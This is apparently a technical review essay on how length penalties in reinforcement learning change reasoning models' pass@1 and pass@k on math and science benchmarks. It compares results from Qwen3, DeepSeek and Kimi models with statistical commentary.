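
C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k that are all wrong. The fraction is the chance that a random choice of k answers contains no correct one. If 2 of 16 answers are correct, pass@8 is 1 − 3,003/12,870, or 77%. Putting the observed solve rate of 2/16 into 1 − (1 − p)^8 gives 66%, and this method underestimates pass@k on average.

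The score for a benchmark is the average over its problems. In this invented example with two problems, training raises pass@1 and lowers pass@8.

| | Solve rate, problem A | Solve rate, problem B | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.5 | 0.1 | 30% | 78% |
| After | 0.7 | 0 | 35% | 50% |

Before training, the chance that at least one of eight attempts would solve problem A was already 99.6%, so the improvement there adds almost nothing to pass@8. For problem B, that chance fell from 57% to zero after training.

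The reverse can also happen. If the solve rates fall from 0.8 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.4, pass@1 drops by 15 points, from 65% to 50%, but pass@8 falls only from 99.8% to 99.1%.

### Six Qwen3 models on AIME 2025

Wu and colleagues measured both quantities on AIME 2025 before and after they trained six Qwen3 models to write less.

| Model | Compression | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 40% | 13.3 → 24.6 | 26.7 → 36.7 |
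| Qwen3-1.7B | 37% | 35.0 → 38.8 | 60.0 → 60.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 47% | 45.4 → 46.7 | 66.7 → 70.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 23% | 75.8 → 76.3 | 90.0 → 86.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 28% | 65.8 → 67.1 | 86.7 → 83.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 26% | 60.8 → 60.8 | 83.3 → 76.7 |

Pass@1 held steady or rose for every model, but pass@8 fell for the three models with the highest initial pass@8. Their reasoning was compressed the least of the six, so heavier compression can't explain those falls.

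The drops are also very small. Two of the three models that dropped lost one problem each, worth 3.3 points, and the third lost two. Together, the six models lost four problems and gained four.

Chance could easily produce changes of this size. Every pass@8 score in the table is a whole number of problems, which suggests that the researchers drew exactly eight answers per problem. A problem with a solve rate of 0.1 would then count as solved in 57% of tests. If an exam had six such problems, the difference between two tests of an unchanged model would have a standard error of about 1.7 problems.

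### Lost solutions or rarer ones

A fall in pass@k may mean that compression removes the rare long solutions to the hardest problems, so extra attempts can't recover them. It may also mean that the model can still find these solutions but does so less often, in which case a few more samples would restore the lost accuracy. As k grows, the gap between the original and the penalised model should persist if the solutions are gone and eventually close if they are only rarer.

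Long answers may matter more for pass@k than for pass@1. *DeepCompress* (2025) compares shorter and longer responses from the same models. The shorter ones have higher pass@1, but the longer ones overtake them in pass@k at large enough k, which was about 64 for one model on AIME 2025. The comparison covers only outputs that the models already produce, so it doesn't show what a model does after training has made its long outputs rare.

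Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation*, argue that an exploratory branch of a long output can lead to the right answer even if much of the output looks redundant. Their method therefore keeps ordinary reinforcement learning for unsolved problems. On solved ones, it trains the model to imitate a running average of its earlier versions, which produced shorter outputs.

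Li, Qin and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed figures in *RoRecomp*. They used a training budget of about 8,000 tokens and built most training batches from only the shorter correct rollouts and the longer wrong ones. Outputs became 83% shorter for the 1.5B distilled model and 74% shorter for the 7B. The table gives the change in points from the original models.

| Benchmark | 1.5B: pass@1 | 1.5B: pass@32 | 7B: pass@1 | 7B: pass@32 |
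|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | +2.4 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| AMC 2023 | +6.0 | +2.5 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Minerva Math | +3.0 | −2.2 | +2.5 | −4.4 |
| OlympiadBench | +2.0 | −3.1 | +1.1 | −2.6 |
| AIME 2024 | +1.2 | −3.3 | −1.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | +3.7 | 0.0 | −5.0 | −3.3 |
| Average | +3.0 | −1.4 | −1.0 | −1.8 |

Li and colleagues consider the drops in pass@32 negligible and conclude that compression mainly removes redundant reasoning. On AIME, pass@32 changes by at most one problem. OlympiadBench is more informative because it has 675 problems. Within 32 attempts, the 1.5B model solved 21 fewer of them and the 7B model 18 fewer, although pass@1 rose for both. This matches the invented example, where the model becomes more reliable on problems it can often solve but stops solving some that it solved only occasionally.

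However, the 7B model's pass@1 gain on OlympiadBench is doubtful. Elsewhere in the paper, the original model scores 60.0% on that benchmark instead of 58.2%, which would turn the 1.1-point gain into a 0.7-point loss. On Minerva Math, pass@1 rises with either set of baseline scores. The fall in pass@32 on Minerva Math may have less to do with reasoning, because a model that varies its rounding or format across 32 answers has more chances to satisfy a strict grader.

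Three studies from 2026 found smaller effects or none:

- Peng and colleagues trained the 1.5B distilled model with a penalty that compares correct rollouts only with each other and weakens as the share of correct rollouts falls. Pass@k stayed above the original model's at every k from 1 to 16 on AMC 2023 and AIME 2025. Compression on AIME 2025 was only 21%, and reinforcement learning without a penalty accounted for 3.1 of the 4.6 points gained in pass@1.
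- Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, added a training stage that rewards correct answers for having useful steps and, more gently, for having few steps. Qwen3-8B's outputs became 16% shorter than before that stage. Pass@128 held on AIME 2024 but fell on the first AIME 2025 paper, where one problem out of 15 is worth 6.7 points.
- *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a model's hidden states instead of penalising length. On AIME 2025, the 7B distilled model's pass@1 rose from 26.9% to 39.0% and its pass@16 from 66.7% to 70.0%. The baseline is suspiciously low, since the same original model scored 39.7% in Gao and colleagues' tests.

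### Pass@k without a length penalty

A fall in pass@k after training isn't necessarily due to the penalty, because ordinary reinforcement learning can also cause it. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) explains that such training mainly reweights solutions the model can already produce. Making the common solutions more likely raises pass@1, but rare correct approaches can disappear.

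The measured effect of reinforcement learning on pass@k varies in size and direction. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) drew 1,024 answers per problem from Qwen3-14B-Base, a model without reasoning training, and from a version of it trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. On AIME 2024, pass@1 rose from 15.7% to 33.5%, while pass@1,024 fell from 90.0% to 83.3%. On AIME 2025 both rose, with pass@1,024 going from 76.7% to 83.3%. Yin and colleagues pooled three years of AIME (90 problems) and found that reinforcement learning raised pass@k at every k up to 32.

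*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) includes a model closer to those used in length-penalty experiments, an 8B Qwen3 model distilled from DeepSeek-R1-0528. After plain reinforcement learning, its pass@256 was one problem lower on AIME 2024 and one higher on AIME 2025. For a Llama model, pass@256 fell by 16.7 points on the first exam and 10.0 on the second. A drop of a few points in pass@k is therefore weak evidence of a length penalty's effect unless the researchers also measured pass@k for a matched baseline. Li and colleagues did not do this for RoRecomp.

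Very large values of k also make lucky guesses more likely on AIME. A program guessing whole numbers below 1,000 at random would have about a 3% chance of hitting the right answer in 32 attempts, a 23% chance in 256 and a 64% chance in 1,024. Models don't guess uniformly, but some of their coverage at large k may come from lucky guesses without valid reasoning.

### Parallel samples in the DLER experiments

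Liu and colleagues measured pass@k on AIME 2024 for the original distilled models and for penalised versions trained with changes meant to stabilise optimisation. The two 7B models had almost the same pass@1, about 55.5%. With four samples, the original reached 77.8% and the penalised model 66.7%. With 16 samples, the scores were 83.3% and 75.2%.

If the average solve rate stays the same while pass@4 falls by 11 points, the model must have become more reliable on some problems and less reliable on others. This is a substantial change on this exam that pass@1 doesn't show. The penalised model did reach 83.3%, but it needed 256 samples instead of 16. This suggests that solutions had become rarer rather than vanished, although the two models may not have solved the same 25 problems.

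The 1.5B model's pass@1 rose, its pass@4 and pass@8 didn't change, and its pass@32 fell by 8.5 points. Chance may account for part of the fall, since measurements of the original 1.5B model's pass@32 also differ: it was 73.3% in the RoRecomp tests, more than 5 points below the 78.7% that Liu and colleagues measured.

Liu and colleagues also found that, on AIME 2024, the 7B model trained with Laser-DE chose tokens less randomly than the original, while the DLER model chose them slightly more randomly. They take the increase as evidence that DLER preserved the model's ability to explore. However, the fall in pass@4 suggests that choosing tokens more randomly doesn't guarantee a wider range of solutions.

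### Comparing models at equal total tokens

Giving both models the same number of samples favours the one with longer answers, because it uses more tokens. The penalised 7B model's answers on AIME 2024 are about a quarter as long as the original's, so four of them use about as many tokens as one original answer. The table therefore compares pass@k with four samples from the penalised model for each sample from the original. For the 1.5B model, four penalised answers use 16% fewer tokens than one original answer, so the comparison slightly favours the original.

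| Samples: original / penalised | 7B: original | 7B: penalised | 1.5B: original | 1.5B: penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 4 | 55.4% | 66.7% | 29.8% | 53.3% |
| 4 / 16 | 77.8% | 75.2% | 53.3% | 67.1% |
| 8 / 32 | 81.3% | 77.7% | 63.3% | 70.2% |
| 16 / 64 | 83.3% | 79.6% | 71.6% | 76.7% |
| 32 / 128 | – | 81.7% | 78.7% | 80.0% |

When the token limit is the length of one long answer, the penalised model is far ahead of the original at both sizes, provided that something can identify the correct answer among its four attempts. With a higher limit, the original 7B model overtakes the penalised one. The penalised 1.5B model stays ahead throughout, but its lead shrinks from 23.5 points to 1.3. Short answers therefore work best when the limit is low, though long ones may be better for a capable model when it is high.

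Short answers compare much better on waiting time, because a graphics processor can generate many answers at once but has to write each one token by token. On one H100, the penalised 7B model produced 256 answers to a problem in 85 seconds on average, less than the original took for one. The original needed 16 answers and 221 seconds to reach 83.3%, while the penalised model took 39% of that time but used about four times as many tokens. A user might accept the extra tokens to get an answer sooner, unless they pay by the token.

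Liu and colleagues also compared pass@k with outputs cut off at 4,000 or 5,000 tokens. Under these limits, the penalised models scored higher than the original models at every k from 1 to 128. Both limits are well below the original models' average output length on AIME, so the comparison mainly shows which models can finish within the limit.

### Choosing among several answers

Pass@k assumes a perfect checker. *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (2026) distinguishes three ways to choose among parallel answers: a majority vote, a reward model trained to score answers, and a perfect checker. No reward model can do better than the perfect checker. For the penalised 7B model, no way of choosing among four answers can exceed 66.7%, and a majority vote would probably do worse.

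A vote works only if the correct answer is the most common one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. As the number of samples grows, pass@k approaches 100%, while the vote becomes almost certain to pick the wrong answer. A length penalty helps the vote if it raises the solve rate on a problem from 50% to 70%, but it may not affect the vote if it lowers the rate from 10% to zero. Voting could therefore hide the loss of rare solutions, as pass@1 does.

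Liu and colleagues don't report majority votes, so we can't tell from their results whether a vote over four short answers beats one long answer. Two studies of models without length penalties give conflicting hints. In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a vote over independent answers beat successive attempts that each built on the previous ones. This held on AIME 2025 for Qwen3-14B, a distilled 14B model and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

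*Reasoning Cache* (2026) reports the opposite on IMOAnswerBench, whose problems are harder. Its method alternates between reasoning and summarising so that a model can work for longer than one output allows. A vote over 16 attempts of 16,000 tokens each did significantly worse than one continuous attempt of 256,000 tokens, although the totals were equal. The two studies used different problems and different sequential methods, but it is plausible that extra attempts help most when a short attempt can solve the problem, and that some olympiad problems need sustained work.

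Methods that sample the same number of answers may also use different numbers of tokens. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026), a study of voting, notes that the number of reasoning tokens varies between calls, so cutting calls by a given percentage may not cut tokens by the same percentage. This matters if a program stops sampling once the vote is settled, because problems that settle early probably have shorter answers. Researchers should therefore count the tokens actually generated.

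### Which measure suits which use

Pass@1 is the right measure for an assistant that gives one answer and has no way to check it. If the system chooses among several attempts by voting or with a reward model, the right measure is the accuracy of its final answer, compared at equal total tokens or equal waiting time, whichever is scarcer.

Pass@k suits tasks where a program can reliably recognise a correct result, such as a formal proof that passes a proof checker. k should be the number of attempts the user has the compute to run, which will usually be higher for the penalised model. For an ordinary mathematics problem whose answer nobody knows, pass@k overstates how often the user will end up with a correct answer.

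Pass@k also matters to developers who plan to train the model further. *DeepCompress* points out that reinforcement learning needs correct answers among the rollouts. With groups of 16 rollouts, pass@16 on the training problems is the share of groups that contain at least one correct answer. A penalised model with the same pass@1 but a lower pass@16 would have fewer hard problems to learn from.

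## Large models trained with weaker and stronger penalties

Nearly all the experiments so far used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. Companies that train much larger models also use length penalties, and since late 2025 some have published results for versions trained with weaker and stronger penalties. These results are a rough check on whether the pattern in small models holds for larger ones, because they describe products rather than controlled experiments. None of the comparisons include a version trained without pressure on length, and other parts of the training usually changed too.

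### DeepSeek-V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale

DeepSeek-V3.2 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it using reinforcement learning with a length penalty, then trained a variant, V3.2-Speciale, with a weaker penalty to explore longer reasoning. The figures below come from the company's report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level questions in many subjects.

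| Benchmark | Speciale: accuracy | Speciale: tokens | V3.2: accuracy | V3.2: tokens | Compression | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 96.0% | 23,000 | 93.1% | 16,000 | 30% | −2.9 |
| HMMT November 2025 | 94.4% | 25,000 | 90.2% | 18,000 | 28% | −4.2 |
| HMMT February 2025 | 99.2% | 27,000 | 92.5% | 19,000 | 30% | −6.7 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 84.5% | 45,000 | 78.3% | 27,000 | 40% | −6.2 |
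| GPQA Diamond | 85.7% | 16,000 | 82.4% | 7,000 | 56% | −3.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 88.7% | 27,000 | 83.3% | 16,000 | 41% | −5.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 30.6% | 35,000 | 25.1% | 21,000 | 40% | −5.5 |

The standard model is less accurate on every benchmark. Its smallest loss is on AIME and its largest is on HMMT February, though its outputs are compressed equally on both. On GPQA Diamond, its outputs are less than half as long, but it loses only 3.3 points. Long reasoning may matter less there because many questions depend on knowledge.

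Chance affects these scores less than those of the small models, because scores near 100% vary less. If DeepSeek drew 16 answers per problem, the standard error of the difference is at most 1.5 points on AIME and 1.3 on HMMT February. On IMOAnswerBench, which has 400 problems, it is at most 2.7 points even with one answer per problem. The HMMT February and IMOAnswerBench losses are therefore probably real, and the AIME loss is borderline. It is less certain whether AIME or HMMT February had the larger loss, because their losses differ by about one problem in 30.

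The penalty's share of the loss is harder to determine. DeepSeek trained Speciale only on reasoning problems, while the standard model's reinforcement learning also covered tool use and alignment with human preferences. Speciale's training also used the data and reward method from DeepSeekMath-V2, an earlier DeepSeek model for mathematical proofs. Either difference could have raised Speciale's mathematics scores at any length, so the table may overstate the penalty's effect. Still, DeepSeek writes that a length constraint holds back the standard model's scores, and that it made the constraint stricter to reduce cost and waiting time.

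### The effort modes of DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek released its next generation of models, V4, on 24 April 2026, the same day Hugging Face published an article about the release, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). V4 comes in two sizes, Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and Flash with 284 billion. Users can switch reasoning off or set the effort to High or Max.

According to the company's own report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the modes began as separate specialist models. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek gave each mode its own length penalty and context window (the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once). It then merged more than ten specialists into one model by on-policy distillation. In this method, the merged model writes an output, and the update moves its next-token probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist. The released model therefore learned its output lengths from specialists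 trained with the penalties.

The table compares High with Max. MMLU-Pro is a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. MathArena Apex contains 12 problems from 2025 competitions that the best models of the time almost never solved. Apex Shortlist is a larger, easier set from the same search.

| Benchmark | Pro: Max | Pro: High | Change | Flash: Max | Flash: High | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
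| MMLU-Pro | 87.5% | 87.1% | −0.4 | 86.2% | 86.4% | +0.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 90.1% | 89.1% | −1.0 | 88.1% | 87.4% | −0.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 93.5% | 89.8% | −3.7 | 91.6% | 88.4% | −3.2 |
| HMMT February 2026 | 95.2% | 94.0% | −1.2 | 94.8% | 91.9% | −2.9 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 89.8% | 88.0% | −1.8 | 88.4% | 85.1% | −3.3 |
| Apex Shortlist | 90.2% | 85.5% | −4.7 | 85.7% | 72.1% | −13.6 |
| Apex | 38.3% | 27.4% | −10.9 | 33.0% | 19.1% | −13.9 |

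On the mathematics benchmarks, both model sizes lose more accuracy as difficulty increases. An 11-point loss on Apex is little more than one problem out of 12, but chance is a less likely explanation given the similar result for Flash and the losses on the larger Shortlist.

Max has advantages besides a weaker penalty. Its system prompt calls for "Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted" and tells the model to write out every alternative it considers. In testing, DeepSeek allowed Max a window of 384,000 tokens and High only 128,000, a limit that could have cut off some of High's attempts at the hardest problems. For Pro in Max mode, DeepSeek also used a different mathematics prompt that asked for a rigorous proof of the answer. It did not make this change for Flash, which still lost more accuracy than Pro on all four mathematics benchmarks.

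Pro's scores on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, don't fit an explanation based on hard reasoning. They fell from 57.9% in Max mode to 46.2% in High, a larger drop than on Apex. Longer reasoning might help a model recall facts, or the modes might differ in ways that have little to do with length. DeepSeek plots token use by mode for Humanity's Last Exam and a coding benchmark but gives no mean token counts for the mathematics exams, so it is unknown how much shorter the reasoning was on those exams.

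### One model with an adjustable penalty

DeepSeek produced a cleaner comparison in September 2026 with V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion parameters excluding a separate memory module. The same weights can produce short or long reasoning, depending on an effort value from 1 to 100 in the prompt.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives the penalty behind this setting. For each training problem, DeepSeek sampled rollouts at several effort levels and compared each rollout only with others at the same level. It subtracted from every rollout's reward

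deduction = min(cap, k · length / reference length)

k = k₀ · e^(−(effort − lowest effort) / τ)

where k₀ sets the overall strength and τ sets how quickly the penalty weakens as effort rises. Suppose k₀ is 0.2, τ is 25, the lowest effort is 25 and the reference length is 10,000 tokens. A 10,000-token answer then loses 0.20 at effort 25, 0.07 at 50, 0.03 at 75 and 0.01 at 100.

Below the cap, this penalty is a fixed amount per token and falls mainly on hard problems. Like the Kimi k1.5 reward, it favours shorter rollouts when all of them are wrong.

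DeepSeek justifies the formula with a simple model of how reasoning helps. Suppose each extra token raises the chance of solving a problem, but by less and less as the output grows. After ℓ tokens, the gain from one more is a·e^(−ℓ/s), where a is the initial gain and s is larger for problems on which accuracy keeps improving for longer. The highest reward comes from stopping where the gain from another token equals its price:

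a · e^(−ℓ/s) = k / reference length

With an exponential penalty, the preferred length rises by the same number of tokens for each step in effort, which makes the setting predictable.

The same assumptions also imply that hard problems lose more accuracy. If the model stops at the preferred length, it gives up all the gains that further tokens would have brought. These add up to

accuracy given up = s · a · e^(−ℓ/s) = s · k / reference length

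The loss is therefore proportional to s. With k = 0.2 and a reference length of 10,000, a problem with s = 500 loses 1 point and one with s = 5,000 loses 10. This happens even if training works perfectly, because the penalty for the extra tokens outweighs the reward for the last few points of accuracy. Better optimisation of the kind Liu and colleagues propose in the DLER paper could not remove this part of the loss.

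DeepSeek tested the model on eight benchmarks. Lowering effort from 100 to 25 shortened outputs by between half and about two thirds on all of them. Accuracy fell by 1.3 points on GPQA Diamond, 2.6 on LiveCodeBench, 11.5 on Apex Shortlist and 40.3 on Apex, from 65.6% to 25.3%. Mean output length on Apex fell from 86,100 tokens to 29,100.

On AIME 2026, mean length fell from 11,400 tokens to 4,600. The model's best score was 100%. DeepSeek reports the lower-effort scores only in a plot, but the theory gives a rough estimate of them. In the theory, the difference in length between two effort levels is proportional to s. That difference is 57,000 tokens on Apex and 6,800 on AIME, so the accuracy loss on AIME should be about an eighth of the loss on Apex, or 5 points.

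This is the best evidence from a large model that similar percentage cuts in length reduce accuracy far more on harder problems. The 40-point loss is about five of the 12 problems, and accuracy also fell on Apex Shortlist. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty. DeepSeek notes that the effort instruction can change the model's strategy directly, and the final training stage distilled more than 40 teacher models into this one. Effort 25 is also lower than any preset level DeepSeek offers customers; those levels correspond to 50, 75 and 100.

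Users can also recover the accuracy that V4.1-Flash loses at low effort by raising the effort setting. A model trained with a single fixed budget has no such setting and may not use extra tokens when they are available.

### Kimi K2.5 and alternating budgets

In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot AI reports that models trained under rigid budgets often can't use a larger budget to solve complex problems and keep cutting their reasoning short, which it calls "length-overfitting". Wu and colleagues' 1.5B model behaved similarly after training with the earlier Kimi reward.

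Moonshot's remedy, Toggle, alternates between two training phases every few steps. In the budget phase, a correct answer earns its reward only if it fits within a length budget for that problem. Moonshot sets each budget once, at the start of training, as a percentile of the lengths of the model's correct answers to that problem. The budget doesn't apply to problems on which the model's average accuracy is below a threshold. In the other phase, correct answers of any length up to the maximum earn the full reward.

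Suppose the threshold is 50% and a problem's budget is 12,000 tokens. If the model solves the problem in seven of eight rollouts, a correct 15,000-token answer earns nothing in the budget phase and the full reward in the other phase. If it solves the problem in only two of eight, the same answer earns the full reward in both phases. Long correct answers to hard problems therefore never count as failures, whereas they would under a plain training budget.

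Moonshot tested Toggle on Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model with about a trillion parameters. Outputs became 25 to 30% shorter on average with a negligible effect on performance, and the model repeated fewer checks and mechanical calculations. When Moonshot trained only on mathematics and programming, outputs also became shorter on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, with slightly lower scores.

The result is encouraging but doesn't show that large models tolerate more compression than small ones. Moonshot gives the results for each benchmark only in a plot, and an average can hold steady even when accuracy on the hardest exam falls. Gao and colleagues' 7B model also lost only a point or two on AIME when its outputs shrank by about a third.

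The finished K2.5 model, which Moonshot trained using Toggle, a method that rewards staying within a token budget, is more accurate than K2 Thinking and usually writes less. On HMMT February 2025, mean length fell from 35,000 tokens to 27,000 while accuracy rose from 89.4% to 95.4%. On the harder IMOAnswerBench, length fell only from 37,000 to 36,000, and accuracy rose from 78.6% to 81.8%. Toggle should shorten outputs less on hard problems, since it often sets no budget for them. But K2.5 was also pretrained on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, which could explain the accuracy gains and affect length too.

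### Whether the loss moves to harder exams

These results suggest that AIME becomes more like an easy benchmark as models improve, with the losses appearing on harder exams instead. This is largely true when the losses are measured in points. Huang and colleagues' DeepScaleR model, with 28% compression, lost 8.9 points on AIME 2024 relative to its matched baseline. DeepSeek-V3.2, with 30% compression relative to Speciale, lost 2.9 points on AIME 2025 and more than twice as much on IMOAnswerBench.

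Much of the change on AIME occurs because scores near 100% have little room to vary. In log-odds, which account for this, DeepScaleR lost 0.39 and V3.2 lost 0.58. V3.2's error rate was nearly three quarters higher than Speciale's on AIME and two fifths higher on IMOAnswerBench. A small loss in points on AIME is therefore weak evidence that large models tolerate shorter reasoning better than small ones.

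The same explanation can't account for the larger losses on Apex. Between Max and High, V4-Pro lost 0.50 in log-odds on Apex, compared with 0.24 on HMMT and 0.18 on IMOAnswerBench. The gap between Apex and the other two benchmarks is much narrower in log-odds than in points, but it remains. V4.1-Flash lost 1.73 in log-odds on Apex, slightly more than the distilled 7B model lost on either AIME exam with a budget of only 1,000 tokens.

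Comparing V4's two sizes gives some support to the idea that the accuracy loss depends on how hard a problem is for the particular model. In Max mode, Pro scores 90.2% on Apex Shortlist and Flash scores 85.7%. In High mode, their scores drop by 4.7 and 13.6 points respectively, and Flash's loss is also larger in log-odds. The comparison lacks token counts, however, so Flash may lose more simply because High mode shortens its reasoning more.

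AIME is still hard for some mid-sized models. *Length Value Model* (2026) tests a penalised Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, apparently the one from Wu and colleagues' experiments. On AIME 2025, its outputs were 15% shorter than the original model's (5,599 tokens versus 6,595), and its accuracy was 51.3%, compared with 60.0% for the original. In Wu and colleagues' own test, outputs were 26% shorter and accuracy stayed at 60.8%.

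The scores in the newer test are consistent with eight answers per problem, which would give the 8.8-point loss a standard error of about 4.5. A moderate loss would fit both tests. The same paper describes a way to steer a model towards shorter outputs as it writes. The original model scored 54.2% when steered to 5,611 tokens, so writing less seems to lower accuracy here even without retraining.

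Apex results may overstate the accuracy loss on olympiad problems in general. MathArena chose problems that leading models failed at their usual output lengths, which could favour problems that need unusually long reasoning. On IMOAnswerBench, a broader sample of olympiad problems, V4-Pro's accuracy fell by less than 2 points.

### Rivals that are shorter and more accurate

Some models write less than their rivals and still score higher. The table gives accuracy, with mean tokens in brackets, from DeepSeek's comparison.

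| Model | AIME 2025 | HMMT February 2025 | IMOAnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 95.0% (15,000) | 97.5% (16,000) | 83.3% (18,000) |
| GPT-5 High | 94.6% (13,000) | 88.3% (16,000) | 76.0% (31,000) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.1% (16,000) | 92.5% (19,000) | 78.3% (27,000) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 96.0% (23,000) | 99.2% (27,000) | 84.5% (45,000) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 94.5% (24,000) | 89.4% (31,000) | 78.6% (37,000) |

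On IMOAnswerBench, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro scores 5 points higher than V3.2 with a third fewer tokens, and comes within 1.2 points of Speciale with 60% fewer. V3.2 scores higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 with shorter outputs, and nearly matches K2 Thinking with 27% fewer tokens.

High accuracy on olympiad problems doesn't always require very long outputs. The number of tokens a problem needs depends on the model, and a model's outputs could become shorter while its accuracy improves. But a stronger length penalty could still reduce a given model's accuracy. Each model has its own token–accuracy curve, and Gemini's may be higher than V3.2's at every length. A version of Gemini trained with a weaker penalty might score even higher, as Speciale does relative to V3.2.

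The models also differ in many ways besides output length. DeepSeek attributes Gemini's broader knowledge to more computation in training, and a model that has learned a useful theorem can apply it without deriving it. Google and OpenAI publish too little about their training to show whether a length penalty explains their models' shorter outputs.

Even the token counts aren't fully comparable, because each developer's models divide text into tokens differently. Reported counts for the same model can also differ. DeepSeek and Moonshot both report a score of 94.5% for K2 Thinking on AIME 2025, but DeepSeek gives the model's mean output as 24,000 tokens and Moonshot gives it as 30,000. On LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek reports the higher count, 29,000 tokens compared with Moonshot's 25,000.
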